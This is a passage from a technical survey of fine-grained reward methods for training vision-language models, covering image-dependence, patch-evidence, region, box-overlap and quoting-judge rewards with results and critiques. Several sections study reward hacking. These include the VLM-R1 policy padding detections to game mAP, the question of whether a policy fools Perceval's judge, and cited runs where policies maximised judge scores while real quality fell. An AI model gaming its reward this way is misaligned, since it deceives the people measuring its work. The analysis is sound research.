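The exact threshold matters little. The average was 47.6% with a threshold of 3.03, 47.0% with 2.45 and 47.3% with 3.26. No ablation uses dependence or entropy alone, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

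### Image dependence and correctness

Suppose a clock shows 2:15 and the model confidently reads it as 3:15. If noise hides the clock, the probability of "3" drops sharply, because the model did get that number from the image. The wrong "3" looks as image-dependent as a correct "2" would. TPAE also uses entropy, which can detect uncertain misreadings, but a confident misreading can have the same probability drop and entropy as a correct reading.

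Gu and colleagues report a case in which LLaVA wrongly mentioned a USB device, and the word received a high share of attention to the image. The dependence scores are also poor at separating good answers from bad ones. Before training, nouns and adjectives in LLaVA's own answers had an average $d_t$ of 1.48, not far below the 1.83 in the reference answers, although 61% of LLaVA's answers contained a hallucination.

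Still, image dependence is related to correctness. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports that only a few tokens in a chain of reasoning depend strongly on the image, and this dependence correlates strongly with factual truth. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that correct answers rely more on visually grounded tokens, and that entropy provides separate information. These correlations make image dependence useful for finding important tokens, even if it can't show whether those tokens are correct.

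The best test of that use comes from Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VPPO, uses the same kind of dependence measure as TPAE to choose which tokens to train on. The final answer still determines whether those tokens become more or less likely. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared different ways of choosing:

| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
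|---|---|
| All tokens (DAPO) | 55.0% |
| A random 40% | 54.8% |
| The 20% with the highest entropy | 56.0% |
| The 40% with the highest image dependence | 57.1% |

Choosing by image dependence beat choosing at random by 2.3 points, so the measure contains useful information. Huang and colleagues explain that entropy misses numbers and labels that the model confidently reads from a diagram. These matter to the solution whether or not the model reads them correctly.

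Rewarding dependence on the image directly is riskier. PAPO, the method in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), adds a loss that rewards the policy for predicting differently with the image than with a corrupted version. When training pushed this difference too far, the policy began to write completely unrelated tokens, and training collapsed. The predictions can differ greatly between the two images even when the text describes neither. An extra loss on the entropy of both sets of predictions prevented the collapse. TPO also rewards dependence directly, but its bonus can't exceed $\log 3$ per token, which may be why it avoids this problem.

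*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, November 2026) compared these methods with a direct check of what the model sees. In its method, MSPO, the model answers separate questions with known answers, such as the length a diagram gives for one side of a triangle. The results train only the image encoder, while the connector and the language model learn from the final answer to the main problem.

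All the methods were trained on the same geometry problems and tested on seven benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO and VPPO both averaged 42.0%, PAPO 41.1% and MSPO 44.0%. VPPO no longer had its earlier advantage, perhaps because its original experiments used a much larger and more varied set of problems.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, MSPO averaged 37.2%, compared with 35.2% for GRPO. The known answers alone don't explain this lead, because the average fell to 34.0%, below GRPO, when Cho and colleagues used both the separate questions and the main problem to train all parts of the model. The direct check improved the model's reading of diagrams only modestly. On new problems, the model gave 7,084 correct answers to the separate questions after MSPO training, about 2.5% more than after PAPO.

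## Verifiers that check regions of the image

A region-level check looks for the part of the image that supports a word. If a caption mentions a fork, some group of patches should look like a fork, and if none does, the word is probably wrong. FiSAO scores a word against the whole image, and TPO and TPAE measure how strongly a word depends on the image, but none of them shows where in the image the support lies.

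Adding up a word's scores across the whole image can hide whether any region matches the word. In a hypothetical image with 576 patches, "cup" scores 0.1 on each of the eight patches that show the cup and zero elsewhere, for a total of 0.8. "Fork" scores 0.002 on every patch, so its total is higher, at 1.15, although no patch looks like a fork. Locations also help verify claims about position, which can't be checked from an object's presence alone.

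The patch statistics described first have so far been used only to detect errors, and ReWEIGH steers a model's word choice without training it. Other researchers have trained models using human marks on regions, the overlap between boxes, and depth maps.

### Words that match no patch

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, compute two statistics for each object word, using values from inside the model that wrote it. The first measures how widely the model's attention spreads over the image. At each layer, they average the attention over the layer's parallel attention heads, keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, and group neighbouring ones into blobs. They drop very small blobs, because models often give a lot of attention to a few irrelevant patches. The Attention Dispersion Score is

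$$\mathrm{ADS} = (1 - m)\,H$$

where $m$ is the attention inside the remaining blobs and $H$ is the entropy of the attention over the other 90% of patches, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the blobs hold 70% of the attention and $H$ is 0.8, the score is 0.24. If they hold 20% and $H$ is 0.95, it is 0.76, which suggests a hallucination.

The second statistic, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency, measures how well the word matches its best patches:

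$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{T}} \cos(h, v_p)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector for the word, $v_p$ is its vector for patch $p$ at the same layer, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the $k$ patches most similar to the word, by default 5% of all patches. Hallucinated words tend to have a high dispersion score and a low consistency score.

A small classifier takes both statistics from every layer as input. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on descriptions of 4,000 COCO images, holding out a tenth for testing, and used GPT-4o to label the hallucinated objects. They report the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random hallucinated word a higher hallucination score than a random correct one. The AUC was 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. The best earlier detector reached 0.85 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for the other two.

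The two statistics overlap a good deal. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, using both raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the better one alone. For LLaVA, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.92, but 0.92 doesn't match the 0.88 in the main comparison.

The detector did much worse on POPE's yes-or-no questions, with an AUC of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.41. Only 6% of the answers were wrong, which lowers F1 but not AUC, so the signal itself must be weaker. One likely reason is that the attention score comes from the word "yes", which doesn't correspond to any region of the image.

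Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from language habits rather than a faulty image encoder. Their results fit that view, but the statistics, like image dependence, would probably miss confident misreadings, such as a spoon taken for a fork. Large things such as the sky could also cause false alarms, because they can fill far more than 10% of the patches.

Nobody has yet shown that these scores work as a reward. They are computed from the policy's own attention and internal vectors, which training changes, so a policy could learn to focus its attention on an arbitrary region of the image and still write "fork" when no fork is there.

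### Steering each word with patch evidence: ReWEIGH

Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, use patches to correct a model while it writes. They pass the internal vector at each image position through the output layer that normally predicts the next word. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary at every position. A patch that shows a cup might rank "cup" third and "fork" nine-hundredth. The evidence for a word $w$ is its average reciprocal rank over the set of positions $P$:

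$$E(w) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_j(w)}$$

They use ranks because probabilities aren't comparable between positions. In LLaVA-1.5, the tenth-ranked word was typically about 14 times more probable at the 90th percentile of positions than at the 10th. An average of probabilities would therefore depend heavily on how concentrated the predictions are at each position.

Some words rank high in almost every photograph, so each word needs its own standard. ReWEIGH takes 500 unlabelled images and records the evidence for $w$ whenever it is a plausible next word. The median is its reference value, $b(w)$. While the model writes, ReWEIGH lowers the raw score $z(w)$ of any plausible word whose evidence falls below its reference:

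$$z'(w) = z(w) - \beta \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{b(w) - E(w)}{b_0}\right)\right)$$

where $b_0$ is the median of all the recorded values and $\beta$ is the largest possible penalty, 1.1 for LLaVA-1.5. Words without a reliable reference keep their scores.

Jeong and colleagues recorded one step for a photograph with traffic lights but no cars. Evidence and reference values are in thousandths:

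| Possible next token | Score before | Evidence | Reference | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cars | 17.00 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 15.90 |
| people | 16.36 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 15.26 |
| traffic | 16.34 | 40.5 | 7.0 | 16.34 |
| ped | 15.04 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 14.92 |

The model would have written "cars". With the penalty it writes "traffic" and goes on to describe the lights.

A penalty of 1.1 cuts a word's odds against an unpenalised word to a third of what they were. If the wrong word was originally more than three times as likely as the right one, the model will still write it. This happens with some confident errors. Of the quarter of object mentions in which LLaVA was most confident, 13.9% were hallucinated. But removing the limit on the penalty made some descriptions repeat themselves, in one case naming an object 122 times, and the share of wrong object mentions rose to 29.7%, compared with 15.6% with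 no intervention.

With the limit in place, ReWEIGH lowered both CHAIR scores for all 11 models tested. Here are five of them, with their coverage of the COCO objects:

| Model | CHAIR-S before | CHAIR-S after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6% | 44.8% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 34.0% | 32.6% | 64.8% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 58.7% |
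| Gemma-3-27B | 53.0% | 50.6% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4% | 54.6% | 75.3% | 74.6% |

Coverage hardly changes, so the gains don't come simply from captions that describe much less. The gains vary a lot, though, and for LLaVA-NeXT the drop is seven captions out of 500. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy didn't change, which again suggests that patch evidence is of little use for judging words like "yes". The method adds about 2% to the time per answer, including the ranking step.

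Part of the effect does not depend on the particular image. When Jeong and colleagues gave LLaVA the evidence from a different photograph, CHAIR-S still fell from 52.6% to 50.2%. With all evidence set to zero, it fell to 49.8%. About a third of the improvement therefore seems to come from penalising certain words regardless of the image. The word-specific references matter more, since using one reference for all words raised CHAIR-S to 58.4%, worse than the original 52.6%.

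In a further experiment, probabilities detected hallucinated words in LLaVA's captions better than ranks did, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.68. But when both signals steered the model with the same average penalty, ranks lowered CHAIR-S to 44.8% and probabilities only to 50.0%. A high AUC, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues report, therefore doesn't show how well a detector will correct a model when it is used as a reward.

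### People marking flaws in generated images: Rich Human Feedback

People have also marked regions for the reverse task, generating images from text prompts. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected marks on about 18,000 generated images, most of them photorealistic and made by versions of Stable Diffusion.

Annotators clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and places that didn't fit the prompt. Each click stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, so a few clicks could cover a flaw. Annotators also marked the prompt words that were missing from the image or shown incorrectly, and scored the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Three people judged every image. Averaging their discs gives a heatmap, with the highest values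 where all three saw a problem.

Liang and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to predict the marks. It produces the heatmaps and scores through separate output layers, and it rewrites the prompt with tags on the words it predicts are misrendered. Its heatmaps had a correlation with the human ones of 0.56 for implausible areas but only 0.21 for mismatches with the prompt. It found 34% of the misrendered words, and 61% of the words it tagged were actually misrendered.

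The mismatch heatmaps are poor partly because some mismatches have no location. If the prompt asks for a dog and the image has none, annotators have no obvious place to click. The same problem arises when a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image, so patch methods for captions look for words without a matching region.

Liang and colleagues used the predicted scores to improve Muse, an image generator of a different type from those that made the training images. They had Muse make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the one with the highest plausibility score if that score was high enough, and fine-tuned Muse on the images they kept. Six annotators then compared images from the original and fine-tuned versions for 100 new prompts. They preferred the fine-tuned version in 52% of cases and the original in 17%, and saw no real difference in the rest.

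This training used only the plausibility score for the whole image. The heatmaps were used separately, to select which areas of a finished image Muse should repaint. The evidence that this works is a handful of examples. *RPO* (2025) also uses the heatmaps for repairs. A model turns them and the misrendered prompt words into short editing instructions such as "Change the red dog to yellow".

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) trained a generator on the heatmaps themselves. Its judge, built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, learned from the same 18,000 images. The judge draws boxes around possible flaws, writes an analysis, then gives the four scores and two heatmaps. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the human ones, compared with 0.59 reported for the earlier model and 0.64 when Guo and colleagues retested it. The heatmaps barely improved, with correlations of 0.57 for implausible areas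 and 0.23 for mismatches.

For training, they changed GRPO so that each pixel of a generated image has its own advantage. For pixel $p$ of image $i$ in a group of $G$ images,

$$\hat{A}_i(p) = \frac{R_i(p) - \mathrm{mean}(R_1(p), \dots, R_G(p))}{\mathrm{std}(R_1(p), \dots, R_G(p))}, \qquad R_i(p) = R_i^{\text{image}} + R_i^{\text{pixel}}(p)$$

where $R_i^{\text{image}}$ comes from the scores and $R_i^{\text{pixel}}(p)$ from the heatmaps. A distorted hand can then lower the advantage of the pixels that show it without lowering that of the sky above. This is credit assignment for images, with pixels in place of tokens.

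Guo and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using ImageReward, a model that predicts human ratings. The score rose from 0.82 to 1.03 with ImageDoctor's scores alone, and to 1.10 after adding the heatmaps. Two other automatic measures also improved. The comparison supports using regions, although no people judged the results. Oddly, the formula compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in other images. One image may show a hand there and another a wall, so the average it subtracts mixes different things.

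Image generators seem to need rewards that target structural artifacts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used rewards all fail to penalise these flaws, and that adding a reward aimed at them made them less common.

### Box overlap as a reward: VLM-R1

If a dataset already marks where objects are, a simple rule can replace the trained judge. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO to draw a box around whatever a phrase describes. The main reward is the overlap between the policy's box $B$ and the correct box $B^*$, known as intersection over union:

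$$\mathrm{IoU}(B, B^*) = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap B^*)}{\text{area}(B \cup B^*)}$$

The intersection-over-union (IoU) reward is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width gets 1/3. Because a box that partly overlaps the target scores higher than one that misses it entirely, GRPO has differences to learn from even when no box in the group is quite right.

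The training phrases described appearance or position. On a harder test, where finding the object takes some general knowledge (such as recognising which player is the goalkeeper), the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 54.8%.

**How the policy exploited the detection reward.** In a second task, the policy was given a list of descriptions, a few of which matched nothing in the image, and had to draw a labelled box around every object that did match. The first reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score averaged over object categories. The standard scoring program ignores any category missing from the image's ground-truth labels, so the policy lost reward for omitting a real object but not for claiming an absent one. It learned to list everything, and its answers grew much longer and filled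 up with duplicate boxes and boxes for objects that weren't there.

Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a penalty for extra boxes:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right) \cdot \mathrm{mAP}$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ is the number of labelled objects and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of boxes in the answer. A policy that draws 12 boxes for three objects now gets a quarter of the reward. The table compares the results on COCO images, where the prompt lists all 80 categories:

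| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.5 | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| GRPO with the mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| GRPO with the penalty | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% |

The model performed worse after training with the reward it gamed than it did with no training. Even recall didn't improve, though a long list of boxes should raise it. With the penalty, the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

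The penalty depends only on the number of boxes, so it works best when the labels are complete. If annotators missed a cup, a policy that correctly finds it loses part of its reward. The penalty may also make a policy too cautious. In the 32-billion-parameter version, precision rose from 57.3% to 74.0%, but recall rose only from 47.6% to 48.7%. Caption training has the opposite loophole because a model can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. In both tasks, the reward needs to account for both false claims and omissions.

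These experiments train a model to locate objects that someone else has named. They don't show whether it then hallucinates less in its own descriptions.

### Spatial rewards for two parts of an answer: SpatialReasoner-R1

Many spatial questions take several steps to answer. To estimate the height of a kitchen island, for instance, a model might take the height of a nearby stool, 75 cm, and add the 20 cm by which the island rises above it. In *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called SpatialReasoner-R1 on multi-step answers that describe the scene and then give the reasoning.

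Several vision-language models proposed steps for the training answers, and a tree search kept the promising ones. The scoring rewards descriptions that match the image and reasoning that is logically sound. It also rewards correct spatial claims in both, which are checked against the image and a depth map, an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is. Claims count for less if they use words such as "approximately" and for more if they bear directly on the question.

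These scores determine which answer in a pair is preferred. They also set the weight of each part in training. Let $\Delta_s$ be the gap between the two answers' scores on part $s$, either the description or the reasoning. Fine-grained DPO, or fDPO, computes

$$w_s = \frac{\exp(\lambda \Delta_s)}{\exp(\lambda \Delta_{\text{desc}}) + \exp(\lambda \Delta_{\text{reason}})}, \qquad \beta_s = \beta\,[1 + \alpha(2w_s - 1)]$$

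and then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{desc}} F_{\text{desc}} + \beta_{\text{reason}} F_{\text{reason}}\big)\big]$$

where $F_s$ is the usual DPO difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, restricted to part $s$. The part with the larger gap gets more weight, and this was usually the reasoning. With the chosen settings, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, a gap of 1.5 for the reasoning and 0.5 for the description gives weights of 1.09β and 0.91β.

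Shen and colleagues tested the model on SpatialRGPT-Bench. Some of its questions ask for a comparison, such as which object is taller, and others for a number or direction:

| Training | Comparisons, 4B | Comparisons, 8B | Numbers and directions, 4B | Numbers and directions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.4% | 79.7% | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| Plain DPO | 79.2% | 91.4% | 56.6% | 68.2% |
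| fDPO | 87.3% | 95.5% | 66.8% | 77.3% |

The 8B model also beat SpatialRGPT-8B, an earlier specialist model that scored 92.7% and 61.4%. In their NeurIPS abstract, Shen and colleagues describe the gains of 4.1% and 9.0% over plain DPO as relative improvements, but they are differences in percentage points.

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from plain DPO on the spatial preference pairs. The further gain from fDPO is surprisingly large for such a small change to the weights. With $\alpha = 0$, fDPO is the same as plain DPO. With $\alpha = 0.1$, neither weight can move by more than 10%, yet the 4B model already averaged 61.8% on the six types of numerical and directional question, compared with 57.9% for plain DPO. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't measure.

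The choice of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ may also inflate the result. The tests of both use the same benchmark as the main comparison, and the best setting's scores almost exactly match the main results. Testing on a second benchmark, with the settings fixed in advance, would give a fairer estimate of what the weighting adds.

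## A judge that quotes the words it finds wrong: Perceval

A generative judge can explain in detail what is wrong with an answer, but training that uses only its verdict discards that detail. Perceval (Min et al., CVPR 2026) keeps some of it by having the judge quote the wrong words exactly. A program then finds those words in the answer and lowers the advantage of their tokens.

Policies trained this way beat plain GRPO in 14 of 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The evidence that they also hallucinate less in their reasoning is much weaker, because it comes from Perceval itself.

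### From quotes to marked tokens

Perceval is a process reward model, so it judges the steps of an answer and not only the result. Given an image, a question and an answer, it first writes out its reasoning, listing the answer's claims about the image and checking each one. It then outputs either the sentence "The response is correct" or a list of the exact strings from the answer that it marks as wrong.

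A program then searches the answer for each string and builds a mask, with 1 for every token inside a quoted string and 0 for the rest. Unlike TLDR, the judge needs no new output layer. A developer can also read its reason for flagging a phrase. But if the judge changes one word of a quote, the search finds nothing and the error goes unpenalised. Min and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

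The quotes can also be much longer than the errors. In a sample verdict from the paper's supplement, the answer describes a man on a bicycle with a promotional surfboard behind him. The judge identifies the object as a tyre and quotes the whole 17-word sentence, including a remark about beach activities. It also marks the claim that the man is riding as wrong, partly because his feet are on the pedals, although that would normally suggest he is riding.

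A judge that quotes wrong words misses some faults. Min and colleagues prompt the judge to look for missing details as well as false ones, but a mask can't mark what the answer leaves out. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, point out that Perceval also misses unjustified confidence. In their example, a model correctly describes some unlabelled capsules, then treats them as vitamins and gives advice about them. Nothing in the description is false, so a hallucination detector has nothing to flag. Their judge scores the description and the conclusion separately, and training with it made a model more likely to decline when an image was ambiguous.

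### Training data from real mistakes

Min and colleagues built the judge's training data in four stages:

1. They chose images and questions, mostly from visual search datasets, where the task is to find a small object in a large image. A smaller share came from mathematics and general questions.
2. Qwen2.5-VL answered each question three times.
3. Gemini-2.5-Pro checked the answers and wrote its reasoning and verdict in Perceval's format.
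4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce these verdicts, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The errors are therefore ones a vision-language model really made, whereas TLDR was trained on edited captions. But the labels are less certain, because Gemini has to find the errors, and Perceval learns to miss whatever Gemini misses. The DetailVerifyBench results suggest that Gemini could miss many, although a small model's errors are probably easier to spot than those in that test. Min and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for Perceval, so we don't know how many errors it finds or how many of the errors it flags are real.

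### How the penalty changes the advantage

The policy earns its reward for the final answer, and GRPO turns the rewards in a group into advantages as usual. For token $t$ of answer $i$, Perceval then changes the advantage to

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat{A}_i|$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the mask and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$. If an answer has an advantage of 0.8, its flagged tokens get 0.72. If the advantage is −0.8, they get −0.88. All other tokens keep the original value.

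A hallucinated phrase in an answer with a positive advantage is therefore still reinforced, but 10% less. Suppose a group has 16 answers, eight correct with an advantage of 1 and eight wrong with an advantage of −1, and a false phrase appears in five of the correct answers and four of the wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, the phrase's advantages add up to 5 − 4 = 1. With Perceval, they add up to 5 × 0.9 − 4 × 1.1 = 0.1, so the penalty removes most of the reinforcement but doesn't reverse it. If the phrase were equally common in correct and wrong answers, the penalty would lower the total from zero to slightly below zero and so discourage the phrase.

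The penalty also disappears when every answer in the group earns the same reward, because it is 10% of the advantage and every advantage is then zero. If the policy answers a question correctly 16 times out of 16 but mentions a parked car that isn't in the image each time, Perceval can flag every mention without any effect on training. Groups with identical rewards become more common as the policy improves.

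Other methods let a false statement reverse the direction of the update. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) introduced one for text, called FSPO, which checks each sentence against reference documents. If a sentence contradicts them, its tokens get a negative advantage even when the answer has a positive one. Supported sentences in a bad answer get a positive advantage. FSPO also adds the average sentence score to the reward, so answers with equally wrong results can still have different advantages. It did better than GRPO with the same combined reward, which suggests that flipping the sign of the advantage helps.

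In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) drop the answer's advantage, arguing that token updates scaled by it can inherit its noise. Their method, also for text, gives every wrong token an advantage of −1 and spreads an equal positive total evenly over the tokens of supported claims. With two wrong tokens and 20 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.1. In all six comparisons, models trained with BALTO were more faithful to the reference documents than models trained with any other method tested. For images, SCAPO gives a negative advantage to any clause that names an absent object.

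Because Perceval's penalty is milder, a mistaken objection does little harm. If the judge flags a true sentence in a correct answer, training still reinforces the sentence at 90% strength. With FSPO's rule, the same mistake would train the policy to avoid the sentence. How strong the penalty should be therefore depends on how accurate the judge is, which the paper does not report.

### Results against plain GRPO

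Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL policies of both sizes, each with a Perceval model of the same size. They used Perceval only for perception questions, and plain GRPO for mathematics and other data.

| Benchmark | GRPO, 3B | With Perceval, 3B | GRPO, 7B | With Perceval, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large images) | 80.10% | 83.25% | 84.29% | 86.39% |
| BLINK (basic perception, such as depth) | 49.13% | 48.75% | 53.55% | 54.49% |
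| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 55.3% | 55.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| MME-RealWorld (practical scenes) | 46.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| RealWorldQA (street and other scenes) | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| MathVision (competition problems) | 23.36% | 26.32% | 27.96% | 30.92% |
| MathVista (mixed visual mathematics) | 65.1% | 65.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.32% | 86.48% | 85.16% | 84.44% |

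The two exceptions are BLINK at 3B and ChartQA at 7B. The consistency elsewhere is encouraging, but the 16 comparisons come from only two pairs of trained models. The paper doesn't repeat any runs, so one run that happened to go well could have raised several scores at once.

V* is the benchmark closest to the training data, and most of the improvement there comes from GRPO. The untrained 3B model scored 60.73%, GRPO added 19 points, and Perceval added another three. V* has only 191 images, so a single score has a standard error of almost three points. Perceval's gain amounts to six more images answered correctly at 3B and four more at 7B.

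Min and colleagues credit the 3B model's gain mainly to better judgement of positions, citing a rise from 86.95% to 90.43%, but their table lists those figures under attributes. The 3B model answered four more attribute questions and two more position questions correctly. The 7B model answered one more attribute question and three more position questions correctly, which fits their explanation better, though the numbers are tiny.

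The 7B model trained with Perceval scored 86.39% on V* without any tools, close to the 87.43% scored by DeepEyes, which can zoom in on parts of the image.

**Transfer to mathematics and charts.** The gains outside perception are more surprising, because Perceval never judged a mathematics answer during policy training. Min and colleagues argue that such problems depend on reading the figure correctly, so better perception helps with them too. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. MathVista scores rose by half a point or less. MathVision scores rose by three points at both model sizes, but nearly all the reported MathVision scores are multiples of 1/304, which suggests that Min and colleagues tested on a 304-problem subset of the 3,040 problems. If so, each gain is nine problems.

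The ChartQA gain at 3B is uncertain for another reason. The main table gives 86.48%, while the test of penalty strengths gives 85.04% for what should be the same model. The lower score would cut the gain from 3.2 points to 1.7.

A more informative baseline than plain GRPO would use the same judge but ignore the locations of the errors, lowering the advantage of every token in a flagged answer. Comparing this baseline with Perceval would show whether finding the exact words helps, or whether it is enough to know that an answer contains an error.

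### Why a stronger penalty did worse

Min and colleagues tried four penalty strengths on the 3B policy:

| Benchmark | $\alpha = 0$ (plain GRPO) | $\alpha = 0.03$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.10% | 81.68% | 83.25% | 78.53% |
| RealWorldQA | 62.17% | 63.09% | 64.92% | 61.78% |
| MathVision | 23.36% | 22.70% | 26.32% | 22.04% |
| ChartQA | 83.32% | 84.44% | 85.04% | 84.56% |

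At 0.3, the policy did worse than with plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks. Min and colleagues attribute this to the length of the quotes. When the judge flags a whole sentence, the penalty also falls on articles, prepositions and correct descriptions, and a stronger penalty harms them more. In the surfboard example, about two of the 17 words are wrong.

BALTO avoids much of this problem by marking only the smallest wrong part of a claim. If an answer says revenue fell by 11.4% and only the figure is wrong, BALTO penalises just the "11.4%". Perceval could probably do the same, since its prompt already allows phrases as well as sentences.

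Long quotes may not be the whole explanation. FSPO also judges whole sentences, and it reverses positive advantages, which would require $\alpha = 2$ in Perceval's formula. It still improved its models, perhaps because its judge was more reliable or because it also rewards true sentences in bad answers. Chance could also explain the differences, since the best and worst settings are nine images apart on V*. The value 0.1 was chosen using benchmarks from the main comparison, so the main results may be slightly too favourable.

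### Cutting an answer at the first error

Perceval can also correct answers after training. When it flags a phrase, the procedure deletes that phrase and everything after it, and the policy continues from the remaining text. Perceval then checks the new answer. This repeats until Perceval finds no errors, for at most $k$ rounds. For example, if an answer correctly locates a white van but then puts a blue truck on the wrong side of it, the policy keeps the part about the van and continues from there.

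A second version adds a short hint after the cut, with an instruction to reconsider and what the judge flagged as wrong. Min and colleagues compared both versions with majority voting, in which the policy answers $k$ times and the most common answer is chosen. All three methods used the 3B policy trained with Perceval, which scores 83.25% on V* and 48.75% on BLINK with a single answer.

| Method, $k = 16$ | V* | BLINK |
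|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 85.86% | 48.41% |
| Cut and regenerate | 89.53% | 49.45% |
| Cut, add a hint and regenerate | 88.48% | 49.38% |

Voting stops helping early, and its V* score is the same with 16 samples as with 8. It can't correct a mistake that the policy makes in most of its answers, whereas a judge can reject that mistake every time. Min and colleagues suspect that the hint helps less because the policy's training data contained little text of this kind, but the two versions' scores on V* differ by only two images.

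The comparison favours regeneration, which uses a second model while voting doesn't. A fairer test would have Perceval check the 16 answers and then take the vote only among those it accepts. The paper also doesn't report the compute used. Regeneration often stops before 16 rounds and rewrites only part of the answer, but the judge has to write a full analysis in every round.

Regeneration also starts only at the first flagged error. If the policy accurately describes the wrong van, the judge may accept that description, and every new attempt will begin with it.

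### Has the policy learned to fool the judge?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Min and colleagues argue that Perceval largely avoids it. As evidence, they show that the share of the policy's answers in which Perceval finds a hallucination falls early in training and then levels off. They reason that a policy learning to deceive the judge would have kept pushing the share down, so the levelling-off indicates real improvement.

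This doesn't follow, because the same judge provides the training signal and the measurement. Suppose that 40% of answers contain an error at the start, and that Perceval catches three quarters of them, so it flags 30%. Later it flags 20%. The policy may now make errors in only 27% of its answers, with the judge as alert as before. Or it may still make them in 40%, phrased so that the judge catches only half. The curve looks the same in both cases. (The example ignores false alarms, which would make the curve even harder to interpret.)

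The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the policy is really improving either, because the share could keep falling with real improvement or level off once the policy had found a perfect trick. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With one of their two judges, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which contained no errors to flag. The share of flagged answers in that run would also have fallen and then levelled off.

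Perceval's policy can't collapse in this way without losing its main reward, which still depends on the final answer. Its benchmark scores also rose, so severe hacking is unlikely. Both points are better evidence against hacking than the curve. Milder hacking is still possible, because the policy could draw fewer objections by making fewer or vaguer claims about the image while still getting the answer right. All eight benchmarks score only final answers, so they wouldn't detect this.

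Min and colleagues also argue that Perceval is harder to exploit because it gives no overall score. The penalty is small, but it still favours wording that the judge accepts. It also shows the policy exactly which words to change, which could make the judge easier to fool.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show how to test for hacking properly. They trained language models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to separate test questions with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the training judge were simply always too generous, its own scores would be higher, but the stronger judge's scores wouldn't fall as a result.

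Vision-language models show the same divergence. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a reward that depended only on the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The reward rose, but a much larger model not used in training rated the answers almost a point lower on a ten-point scale.

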